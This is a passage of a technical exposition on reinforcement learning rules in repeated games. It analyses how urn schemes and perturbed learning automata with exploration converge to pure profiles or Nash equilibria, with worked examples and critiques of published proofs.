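The proved results fit this pattern. Hopkins and Posch consider a game in which each player gets 2 from action U and 1 from action D, whatever the other does. Under Arthur's rule with C below 1, the players converge with positive probability to a profile in which somebody plays D, which is not a Nash equilibrium. This is a special case of a proposition in Posch (1997), *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games*. According to Hopkins and Posch, he also proved that play in two-player games with two actions each cannot converge to a pure profile that isn't a Nash equilibrium if C exceeds every payoff. His theorem that play in these games converges to the set of Nash equilibria when there are strict ones should be read as assuming that condition.

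Posch (1994), in *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm*, worked with C = 1 and reported a conjecture that the process never converges to unstable points on the boundary. The 1997 proposition refutes this conjecture. Multiplying C and all weights and payoffs by the same number doesn't change the strategies, so the game with payoffs of 2 and 1 and C = 1/2 is equivalent to one with payoffs of 4 and 2 and C = 1. In that game, players can settle on the worse action, which pays 2.

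For the urn of Erev and Roth, Hopkins and Posch prove that convergence to a non-Nash profile has probability zero in every finite game with positive payoffs, if all initial weights are positive. It isn't enough that players can't repeat one profile forever, because they could still try the other actions more and more rarely. The proof has two parts:

1. An action's probability in round k is at least its initial weight divided by a total that grows no faster than k. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the player takes the action infinitely often and its weight grows without limit.
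2. Near a non-Nash profile, some player has a neglected action whose expected payoff exceeds the player's average by at least some d > 0. Let x be this action's probability. Once its weight exceeds M²/d, where M is an upper bound on payoffs, the expected value of 1/x no longer rises from round to round. A non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability one, so x can't tend to zero.

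Earlier authors had reached similar conclusions by citing a theorem of Pemantle, under which a random process doesn't converge to an unstable point of its mean-field equation. Hopkins and Posch show that the theorem doesn't apply at a corner, because it requires randomness in every direction around the point. At a corner the randomness vanishes, since a player who gives an action probability zero never tries it. They also prove that in almost all games where both players always receive the same payoff, the urn leads to a pure Nash equilibrium with probability one. This covers the Typewriter Game, where the urn can end at (A,A) or (B,B) but never at (A,B), though the result doesn't determine which one.

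The working paper *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (Beggs, 2002) shows that the urn rule eliminates iteratively dominated strategies if all players use it. A strategy is iteratively dominated if some alternative is better whatever the others do, once earlier rounds of elimination have removed the others' dominated strategies. In two-player games whose payoffs always add up to the same number, average payoffs converge to the value of the game, which is the average payoff each player can guarantee. The strategies also converge in such a game if its only equilibrium is pure, or if its only equilibrium is mixed and each player has two actions.

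Matching pennies meets the last condition, since its payoffs always add up to 3. The three rules can therefore behave differently in this game. With a constant step size, the players end up at a pure profile, where one gets 2 and the other 1 in every round. Under the urn of Erev and Roth, both strategies converge to (0.5, 0.5), and both players average 1.5. Posch proved that under Arthur's rule, the strategies cycle with positive probability. In the 1994 version of the result, they circle the mixed equilibrium forever, but more and more slowly.

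Locking in on a poor action may still be realistic in a model of people. Posch's 1994 paper recounts Arthur's finding that people exploit what they have learned much faster than the urn rule does, and so may get stuck. In Posch's example, one action pays 100 a tenth of the time and 10 otherwise, while another pays 50 nine tenths of the time and 10 otherwise, so their averages are 19 and 46. A person who got 100 on each of the first ten tries of the first action, and only 10 from the second, would stay with the first and stop testing the second.

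Urn-type step sizes prevent players from settling on non-Nash profiles, but Chasparis believes they make the learning rule much less applicable. With engineering applications in mind, Chasparis instead proposes using exploration to reinforce convergence to Nash equilibria.

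## Why vanishing exploration leaves no weight on mixed profiles

Exploration lets players leave a pure profile they have settled on, but it also makes them mix again, because after a single tremble the update gives the new action a positive probability in the player's strategy. When λ > 0, trembles never stop, so players keep returning to mixed strategies. But Chasparis proved that the share of time they spend mixing vanishes as λ goes to 0.

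The theorem appears in the 2017 conference paper and again in the journal version. It covers every finite game with positive payoffs and every constant step size that the rule allows. As λ goes to 0, μ_λ converges weakly to

μ̂ = Σ_s π_s · δ_s,

where s runs over the pure-strategy states, δ_s puts all its probability on s, and the weights π_s add up to 1. These weights form the only invariant distribution of a finite Markov chain with one state for each action profile.

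In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is mixed, yet μ̂ gives it no weight. By symmetry, each of the four pure profiles gets weight 1/4.

Unlike the new theorem, earlier results for this family of rules, which used shrinking steps, could exclude mixed profiles only if the game had a potential function. This is a function of the action profile that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. The earlier results also needed conditions on the function's second derivatives, which Chasparis considers practically impossible to verify with more than two players. Matching pennies has no potential function, because the function would have to rise at every step of a cycle of better replies and still return to its starting value.

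### From one tremble to the next

With n players, nobody trembles in a given round with probability (1 − λ)^n. Let φ = 1 − (1 − λ)^n be the probability that somebody does. Chasparis splits the transition function accordingly:

P_λ = (1 − φ) · P + φ · Q_λ.

Here P is the transition function of the unperturbed process, and Q_λ is the transition function for a round in which at least one player trembles. In the Typewriter Game with λ = 0.02, φ is 0.0396, so such a round occurs about once every 25 rounds. With λ = 0.0001, it occurs about once every 5,000.

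Now pick a round far into a long run and look back to the most recent tremble. It happened t rounds ago with probability φ(1 − φ)^t. Trembles occur with the same probability in every state, so the state just before that tremble has the distribution μ_λ, like the state in any other round. Since then the process has made one step of Q_λ and t steps of P. Writing μP for the distribution that one step of P produces from μ, and similarly for the other transition functions, we get

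μ_λ = Σ_{t=0}^{∞} φ(1 − φ)^t · μ_λ Q_λ P^t.

The same formula follows from algebra alone. Invariance means that μ_λ = φ·μ_λQ_λ + (1 − φ)·μ_λP. Repeatedly substituting the whole right-hand side for the μ_λ in the last term produces the sum one term at a time. After m terms, the remainder has total weight (1 − φ)^m, which tends to zero as m grows.

By the formula, μ_λ is an invariant measure of a second chain, which Chasparis calls the lifted chain. Each step of this chain is a round with a tremble followed by a random number of noiseless rounds. This grouping of rounds is exact for every λ > 0, and approximations are needed only when λ goes to 0.

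### Settling before the next tremble

As λ falls, the noiseless stretches get longer. The probability that a stretch lasts fewer than T rounds is 1 − (1 − φ)^T, which tends to zero for any fixed T. With two players and T = 100, it is 98% at λ = 0.02 but only 2% at λ = 0.0001. Since the unperturbed process settles at a pure profile with probability one, a long enough stretch should end close to a pure-strategy state. Let Π(z, ·) be the distribution of the final pure-strategy state when the unperturbed process starts at z. The claim is that, for small λ, Π can replace the noiseless stretch.

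The proof requires that, for every bounded continuous function f of the state, the expected value of f after t noiseless rounds converges to its expected value under Π at a speed that doesn't depend on the starting state. Convergence from each starting state isn't enough, because μ_λ changes with λ and might put more and more weight on states from which the players take longer and longer to settle. For example, if a number between 0 and 1 is squared every round, it tends to 0 from every start below 1, but it takes longer the closer it starts to 1, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for all starts.

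Chasparis derives this uniform convergence from a general theorem on Markov chains, after checking that the state space is locally compact and separable and that P has an invariant measure. These conditions can't be sufficient. A chain that alternates between two points satisfies both, since the measure that puts probability 1/2 on each point is invariant, but the expected value of f alternates forever instead of converging. Chasparis repeats the step in the 2025 paper on aspiration-based learning.

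The conclusion is still correct because it follows from c, the earlier lower bound on the probability that an attempt to settle succeeds.

1. Since c is the same for every starting state and long failed attempts are geometrically rare, the probability that the players still haven't settled after t rounds is at most C·r^t, where C and r < 1 depend on the game and on ε but not on the starting state.
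2. Once the players have settled, each round shrinks the distance of every strategy from its corner by at least a fixed factor.
3. After enough rounds, the state is therefore within any given distance of its final pure-strategy state with probability close to 1, whatever the start. On a compact space, a continuous function changes little over short distances, and equally little everywhere. Its expected value after t rounds thus approaches its expected value under Π uniformly.

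The bound also shows that the limiting expected value of f is continuous in the starting state, which the rest of the proof needs. The expected value after t rounds is continuous by the weak Feller property, and a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. So if the players start with slightly different strategies, the probability of ending at each pure profile changes only slightly.

### The chain that remains

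A round with a tremble may contain several. Given that somebody trembles, the probability that at least two players do is

ψ = 1 − nλ(1 − λ)^(n−1) / (1 − (1 − λ)^n),

which is about (n − 1)λ/2 for small λ. With two players and λ = 0.02 it is 1%. (The conference paper omits the factor (1 − λ)^(n−1), which would make this probability −1%; the journal version has it right.) Let Q be the transition function of a round in which exactly one player trembles, each player being equally likely. As λ goes to 0, the difference between Q_λ and Q vanishes, and the theorem follows in four steps.

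1. The state space is compact, so any sequence of exploration rates tending to 0 has a subsequence along which μ_λ converges weakly to some measure μ̂.
2. Along that subsequence, one step of the lifted chain approaches one tremble followed by complete settling, QΠ. The approximation is uniform, and expected values under QΠ vary continuously with the state, so the limit satisfies μ̂ = μ̂QΠ.
3. Since Π always leads to a pure-strategy state, μ̂ puts all its probability on such states.
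4. On the pure-strategy states, QΠ is a finite Markov chain with a single invariant distribution π. Every subsequence therefore has the same limit, and the whole family μ_λ converges to it.

Step 4 depends on which moves the finite chain can make. When the players are exactly at a pure profile and one of them trembles into a new action, that player mixes between its old action and the new one, while the others still have pure strategies. The player who trembled eventually settles on one of the two actions, so each move of the finite chain changes the action of at most one player.

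In the Typewriter Game with ε = 0.1, the next tremble from the pure-strategy state at (A,B) is the row player trying B with probability 1/4. The payoff of 3 then raises the probability of B in the row player's strategy to 0.3. From there, the player repeats B forever with probability 0.3 · 0.51 · 0.657 · …, or about 4.2%. The finite chain therefore moves from (A,B) to (B,B) with probability at least 1%. The probability can be higher because the player might also return to A for a while before settling on B.

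In any game the theorem covers, the same calculation gives every change of a single action a positive probability. The chain can therefore move from any profile to any other in at most n moves, by changing the players' actions one at a time. A finite chain in which every state can be reached from every other has exactly one invariant distribution, and that distribution gives every state positive weight.

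At a fixed step size, every pure profile keeps some weight in μ̂, including (A,B), where each player has a better reply. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out pure profiles that aren't Nash equilibria. Chasparis acknowledges in the conference paper that the pure-strategy states may include such profiles, and leaves excluding them to further analysis.

### How much time players spend mixing

Trembles become rarer as λ falls, but the mixing that follows each of them doesn't last longer. Fix a distance δ > 0, and let K be an upper bound, over all starting states, on the expected number of rounds that the unperturbed process spends farther than δ from every pure-strategy state. The geometric bound on settling times makes K finite. In the sum for μ_λ, each factor (1 − φ)^t is at most 1, so the μ_λ-probability of being farther than δ from every pure-strategy state is at most

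φ · K ≤ nλK.

The time players spend away from the corners is therefore at most proportional to λ. This bound is a rate of convergence, which the theorem as stated doesn't include.

An exact formula exists for a single player with two actions that both pay u. Let s = ε·u, and let x be the probability of one action. The product x(1 − x) measures how mixed the strategy is, since it is 0 at the pure strategies and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at (0.5, 0.5). Under μ_λ, the expected value of x² is the same before and after a round, and solving that equation gives

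average of x(1 − x) = (1 − s)λ / (2s + 4(1 − s)λ).

With s = 0.2, this average is 0.034 at λ = 0.02, 0.0039 at λ = 0.002 and 0.0004 at λ = 0.0002. Both actions give this player the same payoff, so its strategy becomes nearly pure only because repetition reinforces whichever action it happens to play.

In games with several players, play is even less often near profiles at which two players mix, such as the mixed equilibrium of the Typewriter Game. After a tremble near a pure profile, only the player who trembled mixes noticeably. For both players to mix, another tremble usually has to occur before the first player has settled. The share of time near the mixed equilibrium therefore falls faster than λ.

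### Earlier versions of the argument

Chasparis traces the idea of one tremble followed by noiseless play to work on aspiration learning, in which players keep an action as long as its payoff meets their expectations. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) analysed two players with two actions each. A player whose payoff falls below its aspiration level switches actions with some probability, and the level moves slowly towards the payoffs received. Occasional trembles shift the aspiration level, not the action. Between trembles, the players settle on a pure profile with aspirations equal to payoffs. If trembles are rare and aspirations adjust slowly, the players cooperate most of the time, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

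Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2013) extended the method in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, describing the long-run behaviour of aspiration learners through an equivalent finite chain. The 2017 papers apply the same reduction to players who use mixed strategies.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, obtained a parallel result for a population with a fixed number of agents, who each use one of K strategies and copy one another. Agents can't copy a strategy that nobody uses, so once they all use the same strategy, nothing changes until a mutation occurs. The share of agents using a strategy corresponds to the probability that a learning player gives to an action, and a mutation corresponds to a tremble.

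Fudenberg and Imhof proved that, as mutations become rare, the invariant distribution converges to that of a K-by-K matrix, where K is the number of strategies. The matrix entry for a move from strategy i to strategy j is the probability that a single j-mutant appears among i-players, multiplied by the probability that its strategy then takes over the population. If mutations have a small probability m, the population contains two strategies for a share of time of order m, and three or more for a share that vanishes faster than m. The learning rule has the same pattern, with profiles where one player mixes corresponding to populations with two strategies, and profiles where several players mix corresponding to populations with three or more.

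In their proof, however, they observe the process only in the rounds when the whole population uses one strategy. This works because their state space is finite, so the population returns exactly to such states. A learning player's strategy never returns exactly to its corner once it has left, so an analogous chain of visits to the pure-strategy states would end after the first departure. Counting from tremble to tremble avoids this problem but requires proving that convergence is uniform over starting states in a continuous space. With finitely many states, this uniformity is automatic.

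Under Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem, the limit can also put all its weight on a single state. In one of their examples, an odd number of agents sit in a circle and each interacts with two neighbours. A single mutation can dislodge only one of the two uniform conventions, so the other gets all the weight. Perturbed learning automata at a fixed ε can't produce this outcome, because a single tremble is enough to dislodge any pure profile.

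*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) treats games between several populations, each with its own mutation rate. Like Chasparis, it uses positive payoffs, which it calls fitnesses. It excludes best-response dynamics and fictitious play, in which players choose a best reply to what others do or have done. Such players can adopt an action that nobody has been using, so a uniform population can stop being uniform even without mutations.

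*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) still uses this method. It models a population in which one mutant at a time appears and either dies out or takes over, and it treats populations with two strategies as transient. The model assumes what the theorems prove, that mixed populations have no lasting weight, because the next mutant appears only after the population has become uniform.

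### What each assumption contributes

The theorem fails if all payoffs are zero, because even mixed strategies then never change, whatever λ is. A few zeros can also break the proof. If we subtract 1 from every payoff in matching pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Losing then leaves a strategy unchanged, so a loser who mixes will sooner or later try the other action. Players who start with mixed strategies therefore never settle on one profile, even without trembles, and Π no longer describes the end of a noiseless stretch. Negative payoffs are worse, because a player who trembled into an action of probability zero and got a negative payoff would have to give that action a negative probability.

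The size of the reinforcement matters much less than its sign. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (Chasparis, 2018) extended the rule so that a player reinforces an action less when its payoff falls below the player's running average payoff, called the aspiration level. Chasparis later added bounded noise to the payoffs. The theorem still holds as long as the reinforcement stays above a fixed positive level, because repeating a profile then drives strategies to that profile's corner. But the 2025 version is wrong to claim that aspiration levels also concentrate at single points when there is noise, since only the actions and strategies do. Aspiration levels follow the noisy payoffs with a constant step size, so they keep fluctuating even when the players always repeat the same profile.

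The bound c relies on a constant step size ε. If the step size falls from round to round, the transition probabilities change over time, so there is no fixed transition function for which μ_λ could be invariant. The outcome can also change. In matching pennies, for example, the urn of Erev and Roth leads to the mixed equilibrium.

The claim that the state just before a tremble has distribution μ_λ relies on the assumption that trembles don't depend on the state. If players trembled more often in some states than in others, those states would be overrepresented among the states just before a tremble. Suppose the probability of a tremble near the pure-strategy state s were λ·r_s, with a different positive number r_s for each state. The players would still spend almost all their time near pure profiles, but each stay near s would last for a time proportional to 1/r_s, and the weights on the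 pure profiles would change accordingly.

An example from Fudenberg and Imhof shows how large this effect can be. In a population of 10 agents with three strategies and equal mutation rates, the second strategy has a limiting weight of 6.1%. If the agents who use it mutate a hundred times less often, its weight rises to 86.7%. In a population of 50, the second strategy has almost no weight under equal rates, so the same change raises it only to 0.4%.

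The theorem can also fail entirely when trembles depend on the state. Suppose a player trembled with probability λ times the total probability of all its actions except the most likely one. A player with a pure strategy would then never tremble. Every pure-strategy state would be absorbing for every λ, and the invariant measure would no longer be unique.

The remaining assumption is that λ goes to 0 while ε stays fixed. The bound K on the time spent mixing depends on ε, and settling takes longer when steps are small. In the single-player formula with λ fixed at 0.02, reducing s from 0.2 to 0.002 raises the average of x(1 − x) from 0.034 to 0.238, close to its maximum of 0.25. Taking ε to 0 first can therefore turn a nearly pure strategy into an evenly mixed one.

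### The jump at λ = 0

Every weak limit of μ_λ is an invariant measure of the unperturbed process. Let f be a bounded continuous function, and let Pf be its expected value after one noiseless round. Since μ_λ is invariant for P_λ, the average of f − Pf under μ_λ equals the average of P_λf − Pf. The two processes agree with probability 1 − φ, so this average is at most 2φ times the largest absolute value of f. This bound tends to zero, so f and Pf have the same average in the limit. Fudenberg and Imhof use the same observation for finite chains.

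Every weighting of the pure-strategy states is invariant at λ = 0, but only one of these weightings is the limit of μ_λ as λ → 0. The number of invariant measures increases from one to infinitely many when λ reaches zero.

Chasparis overlooks this jump in one step of the published proof. To show that μ_λ has a limit, he takes an arbitrary invariant measure of P and argues from the inequality above that μ_λ converges to it. Since the measure is arbitrary, the same argument would show that μ_λ converges to every invariant measure of P at once. The inequality only controls averages of functions f − Pf, which are zero at every pure-strategy state, so it doesn't distinguish between different weightings of the pure profiles. The limit comes from compactness instead, as in step 1 of the proof above.

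The jump arises because the size of λ cancels out of the equations for the weights. For small λ, the probability of leaving one pure profile for another in a given round is roughly φ times the corresponding probability in the finite chain. In the long run, the flow into each profile must equal the flow out of it. Both flows are proportional to φ, so dividing by φ leaves the same equations for the weights however small λ is. At λ = 0 both flows are zero, and any weights satisfy these equations. When λ is small, halving it roughly doubles the time between moves from one pure profile to another but hardly changes the share of time the players spend at each.

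## Why a positive exploration rate removes pure profiles that are not equilibria

At a fixed step size, (A,B) in the Typewriter Game keeps some of the long-run weight however small λ becomes, although both players have a better reply there. The results that exclude such profiles instead hold λ at a fixed positive value and let the step size shrink over time. Chasparis and colleagues (2011) used step sizes of 1/(k^ν + 1), with ν above 1/2 and at most 1. These have an infinite sum, so the players can still move any distance at any stage. Their squares have a finite sum, so the random part of the updates eventually dies out. With shrinking steps there is no invariant measure to study, but the strategies can converge even while the trembles continue.

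### The mean-field equation with exploration

Let σ_ia = (1 − λ)·x_ia + λ/|A_i| be the probability that player i actually plays action a, trembles included. Let U_ia be the player's expected payoff from a, given the probabilities with which the others actually play. In each round, x_ia can move in two ways:

- With probability σ_ia, the player plays a, and x_ia rises by the step size times the payoff times 1 − x_ia.
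- With probability σ_ib, it plays some other action b, and x_ia falls by the step size times the payoff times x_ia.

Adding up the expected changes and dividing by the step size gives the mean-field equation

dx_ia/dt = σ_ia·U_ia − x_ia · Σ_b σ_ib·U_ib,

where b runs over all of player i's actions, including a. At step size ε, one unit of the time t corresponds to 1/ε rounds. If the step size is 1/(k + 1), each further unit multiplies the number of rounds played by about 2.7.

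At λ = 0, σ_ia equals x_ia and the right-hand side becomes x_ia·(U_ia − Σ_b x_ib·U_ib), which gives the replicator equation. A rest point is a strategy profile where the right-hand side is zero for every player and action. For the replicator equation, this happens exactly when each player gets the same expected payoff from every action they use. A player with a pure strategy uses only one action, so every pure profile is a rest point, even if it is not a Nash equilibrium.

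### Near a corner

Suppose every player is close to a pure profile and one of them has two actions. Its current action pays a, the alternative pays b, and y is the probability of the alternative in its strategy. The player actually takes the alternative with probability of about y + λ/2. If we drop products of small quantities, the mean-field equation becomes

dy/dt ≈ (b − a)·y + λb/2.

The first term is the replicator equation, which vanishes at y = 0. The second comes from trembles and is positive even there, so no corner is a rest point any more. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives

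y = λb / (2(a − b)).

If a is larger than b, this is a small positive number, and the rest point moves from the corner to just inside the strategy space. If b is larger, the number is negative and can't be a probability, so there is no rest point near the corner. A pure profile therefore still has a rest point nearby if every player's alternatives give strictly lower payoffs, but not if even one player has a better reply.

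For the Typewriter Game with λ = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Corner | Player | Current payoff a | Alternative payoff b | Solution for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | either | 4 | 2 | 0.005 |
| (B,B) | either | 3 | 2 | 0.010 |
| (A,B) | row | 2 | 3 | −0.015 |
| (A,B) | column | 2 | 4 | −0.010 |

Solving the full equation changes the first two approximate values only slightly, to 0.0051 and 0.0106. Both rest points attract nearby strategies, because y returns to its rest value at a rate of about a − b, which is 2 near (A,A) and 1 near (B,B). At (A,B), both players' probabilities of switching grow from zero. The column player's probability of A reaches 0.1 after about 1.2 units of time. Reducing λ to 0.0001 lengthens this time to only 3.5 units, because the growth is exponential once it has started.

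The approximation assumes that λ is small, and in this game even fairly low values are too large. As λ rises, the rest point near (B,B) moves inwards and the one near the mixed equilibrium moves towards it. They meet when λ is about 0.073. Above that value the only rest point is near (A,A), so too much exploration also rules out (B,B), which is a strict equilibrium.

Pure equilibria that aren't strict can disappear at any positive λ. If both of a player's actions always give a payoff of a, the probability y of playing one of them follows exactly dy/dt = aλ(1/2 − y), and the player drifts to an even mixture. In 2008, Chasparis and Shamma simulated three players who choose whom to link to, with λ = 0.01 and a step size of 1/(k + 1). They showed a run that settles on a network that is a non-strict Nash equilibrium. The run lasts 100 rounds, or about 5 units of time. In that time, trembles would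 on average move less than 0.02 of a player's probability to any equally good action, so the run is too short to show whether the players stay at that network.

### From the equation to the players

The mean-field equation describes only averages, and without exploration the players can get stuck at a corner even when their average update leads away from it. A fixed, positive λ rules this out. To see why, suppose some player has a better reply at a corner, and let y be the probability of that reply.

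1. Within some distance δ of the corner, the better reply pays more than the player's average payoff. If λ is small enough, the expected rise of y in round k is then at least c times the step size, where c is positive and proportional to λ.
2. The difference between each actual change and its expected value averages zero and is at most proportional to the step size. Since the squared steps have a finite sum, the total of these differences converges with probability one.
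3. If the players stayed within δ of the corner from some round on, the expected rises would add up to infinity while the random part stayed bounded. But y can't exceed 1, so the players must leave.

Players who come back will leave again, so their strategies can't converge to that corner. Exploration also pushes players away from the corner of a strict equilibrium, but only as far as a nearby rest point, whose distance from the corner is proportional to λ. At a profile with a better reply, the distance δ doesn't shrink with λ.

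The mean-field equation is accurate near a corner only if many trembles occur in one unit of time. A player with two actions trembles into the alternative λ/(2ε) times per unit on average. With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, the player does so 50 times per unit, and in the Typewriter Game each tremble moves the strategy by at most 0.0004. With the same λ and ε = 0.1, the player does so once in 20 units, and a single tremble into the better reply at (A,B) moves the strategy by 0.3 or 0.4. If the step size shrinks while λ stays fixed, trembles eventually become frequent and small. But if λ goes to 0 at a fixed step size, trembles become ever rarer, and the average update no longer describes what the players do.

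### Why the standard theorems fail at λ = 0

A pure profile where some player has a better reply is an unstable rest point of the replicator equation. Pemantle's theorem on unstable points doesn't exclude it, because the theorem requires randomness in every direction and the randomness vanishes at pure profiles. Hopkins and Posch point to a later theorem by Brandière that requires randomness only in the unstable directions. This theorem covers unstable mixed equilibria, but not pure profiles that aren't equilibria, because there even the unstable directions have no randomness.

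By a second standard theorem, learning with steps of order 1/k converges to a point if that point attracts every solution of the mean-field equation. Corners do not quite meet this condition. In a game where one action always has the higher payoff, solutions of the replicator equation converge to that action from every starting point except those that give it probability zero. Hopkins and Posch show that this exception makes the theorem inapplicable. According to Chasparis and colleagues, an earlier proof that learning automata converge to Nash equilibria in some potential games did not account for this problem.

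Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, worked out how much the outcome depends on the step size in the simplest case, where a single player uses the original reward-inaction scheme to choose between two actions. Actions A and B succeed with probabilities p_A and p_B, where p_A is larger. Solutions of the scheme's mean-field equation always converge to A if A starts with positive probability. The paper calls B a "noiseless trap".

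With a constant step size γ, a player who starts with probability x on the better action ends up at the worse one with probability at least (1 − x)^(1/(p_B·γ)). For x = 0.1, p_B = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, this bound is 12%. With steps of (C/(n + C))^α in round n, where α is between 0 and 1, the player is certain to avoid ending up at the worse action if and only if α = 1 and C is at most 1/p_B. If p_B is 0.5, C = 2 is therefore safe and C = 3 is not. Both have the same mean-field equation, so that equation alone can't show whether a step sequence is safe. Lamberton and colleagues also give two step sequences that both behave like 1/(p_B·n) in the long run, only one of which is safe.

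A constant exploration rate λ removes this sensitivity. It raises the probability of any action whose probability is zero, so every rest point lies strictly inside the strategy space, where the updates are random in every direction. Theorems like Pemantle's then apply to all the remaining unstable rest points. In 2008, Chasparis and Shamma stated that under their rule, if λ is positive, the players converge with probability zero to a linearly unstable rest point, meaning one from which some small deviation grows exponentially. In 2012, they again presented the perturbation as a way to analyse behaviour at the boundary.

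### Trembling only near a corner

A constant λ also shifts the mixed rest points, which makes them harder to keep track of. In 2011, Chasparis and colleagues therefore let each player's exploration rate depend on its own strategy. If m is the largest probability in the strategy, the player trembles with probability

λ·((m − β)/(1 − β))² if m ≥ β, and 0 otherwise,

where β is a number just below 1. With β = 0.995 and λ = 0.001, a player with a pure strategy trembles once in 1,000 rounds, one with m = 0.9975 once in 4,000, and one with m below 0.995 never. Corners therefore lose their status as rest points, while rest points in the interior stay exactly where they were.

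For this version, they state two lemmas about rest points near the corners. The first covers two cases. If a corner is a strict Nash equilibrium, then for every sufficiently small λ there is a rest point inside the strategy space that varies smoothly with λ and tends to the corner as λ goes to 0. If the corner isn't a Nash equilibrium, some neighbourhood of it contains no rest point when λ is sufficiently small. The second lemma is that the rest points near strict equilibria are locally asymptotically stable, meaning that solutions starting close enough converge to them. Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer (2015) continued this approach in *Nonconvergence to saddle boundary points under perturbed reinforcement learning*, using a strategy-dependent perturbation to exclude convergence to pure profiles that aren't Nash equilibria.

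The lemmas describe play near the corners. To show that play converges from any start, the 2011 paper assumes a smooth non-negative function V of the strategy profile that falls along every solution of the replicator equation, except at rest points. Since V can't fall below zero, the solutions must approach rest points. The theorem states that, for β close to 1 and λ small, the players' strategies converge with probability one to a set close to the rest points of the perturbed equation. These rest points are the mixed equilibria in the interior and the displaced pure equilibria.

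A potential function supplies such a V. In the Typewriter Game, both players always receive the same payoff, so their common expected payoff is a potential, and V can be its maximum minus its current value. Along the replicator equation, the potential rises at a rate equal to the sum, over the players, of

Σ_{a<b} x_ia·x_ib·(U_ia − U_ib)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of player i's actions. This is the variance of the expected payoff across the actions a player might draw. It is zero only if all the actions in use pay the same, which is the condition for a rest point.

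The theorem also needs the game to have no rest points on the boundary of the strategy space other than the corners. Chasparis and colleagues consider this condition mild. It is mild for two players with two actions each, but with three actions it excludes many ordinary games. In an example from Hopkins and Posch, each player gets 4 if both choose U or both choose D, and 2 if one chooses U and the other D. A third action always gives a payoff of 1. If both players mix U and D equally and never use the third action, they are at a rest point on the boundary. Small changes in the payoffs shift this point but don't remove it.

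The condition matters more when players tremble only near a corner. Suppose the third action yields 3.5. It is then a better reply to the even mixture than U or D, which yield 3 each. But players who mix evenly never tremble under the 2011 rule, so the third action keeps probability zero and the profile remains a rest point. With a constant λ, that probability would start to rise. Trembling only near corners therefore removes non-Nash corners but can leave other non-Nash rest points on the boundary.

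The 2011 paper illustrates the escape from a non-Nash corner by solving the perturbed equation numerically for the Typewriter Game, starting at (B,A) with λ = 0.001 and β = 0.995. It reports that the solution ends at (B,B). The solution leaves (B,A), but the payoffs lead it to (A,A) instead. The row player gains 2 by switching and the column player only 1, so the row player's probability of A grows twice as fast as the column player's probability of B. The column player stops gaining from the switch once the row player's probability of A reaches 1/3, and by then the column player has moved only a few per cent of its probability to B.

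### Mixed equilibria

Exploration doesn't remove interior rest points. In the Typewriter Game, the mixed equilibrium stays at probability 1/3 on A for both players if they tremble only near a corner. With a constant λ of 0.01, the corresponding rest point is at 0.324. Excluding non-Nash pure profiles therefore isn't enough to establish convergence to pure equilibria, as Chasparis notes.

This equilibrium is a saddle, a type of unstable point. A small deviation from it grows at a rate of 2/3 if both players' probabilities of A are too high by the same amount, and shrinks at the same rate if one is too high and the other equally too low. Since play there is random in every direction, the players converge to it with probability zero. Hopkins and Posch show that mixed equilibria are always saddles in two-player games where both players receive the same payoff, so the same reasoning applies to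 them all.

The 2011 paper takes another route, and its proof has a gap. Near a mixed equilibrium, the first-order change in the potential can be zero, so the proof relies on the second-order term. For two players with two actions and a common payoff matrix d, the expected value of this term in one round is

ε²·x_1·(1 − x_1)·x_2·(1 − x_2)·(d_11 − d_12 − d_21 + d_22)·(d_11² − d_12² − d_21² + d_22²),

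where x_1 and x_2 are the players' probabilities of their first actions. At the mixed equilibrium of the Typewriter Game, this is about 2.5·ε². It is positive, so the potential tends to rise, and the paper concludes that the players must leave.

That conclusion requires the expected rises to have an infinite sum. But they are proportional to the squared step size, and the squared steps have a finite sum by assumption. With ν = 1, the rises from round 100 onwards add up to only about 0.025, which doesn't force the players out of a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The result for the Typewriter Game is still correct, because the equilibrium is a saddle.

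Neither kind of argument can work in matching pennies. The game has no potential, and the solutions of the replicator equation circle the mixed equilibrium in closed loops, so no function V can decrease all the way around a loop. If the players tremble only near a corner, the dynamics near the equilibrium don't change. A constant λ turns the loops into inward spirals. Near the equilibrium, deviations shrink at a rate of 1.5λ as they rotate. For λ = 0.01, each turn takes about 12.7 units of time and reduces the deviation by 17%. Convergence can be extremely slow in practice, because with a step size of 1/(k + 1), each turn multiplies the number of rounds played by about 300,000.

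Bauer, West and colleagues (2025) find the same effect without trembles in *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games*. At each update, their rule adds a small pull towards a fixed mixed strategy. As they note, interior rest points of the replicator equation can't be asymptotically stable, but the pull makes the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies attracting. For zero-sum games, they prove that players return infinitely often to any chosen neighbourhood of the equilibrium if the step size and the pull are suitably small. This is a weak property, because players of the Typewriter Game with a fixed step size also return infinitely often to the area near their mixed equilibrium, yet spend almost no time there. In their simulations of matching pennies, however, the strategies did approach the equilibrium.

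For perturbed learning automata with a constant λ, the even mixture is the only rest point in matching pennies. At each of the four corners, the loser gets 1 but would get 2 by switching, so the formula for y gives −λ and no rest point remains nearby. By Chasparis and Shamma's 2008 convergence result, if λ stays fixed and positive while the step size shrinks, players converge to an attracting rest point with positive probability. Here, they can therefore learn the mixed equilibrium but can't settle at a corner. If instead λ goes to 0 at a fixed step size, all the weight ends up on the corners.

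## How much weight each pure profile receives

At a fixed step size, the weights of the pure profiles in μ̂ are the stationary distribution of the finite chain described earlier, in which each move changes at most one player's action.

Let s(a→b) be the probability that player j, after trembling from an action with payoff a to one with payoff b, settles on the new action. The other players keep their pure strategies, so this probability depends only on a, b and ε. The next tremble is by j and to this action with probability 1/(n·|A_j|), so the chain makes the move with probability s(a→b)/(n·|A_j|).

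### The tree formula

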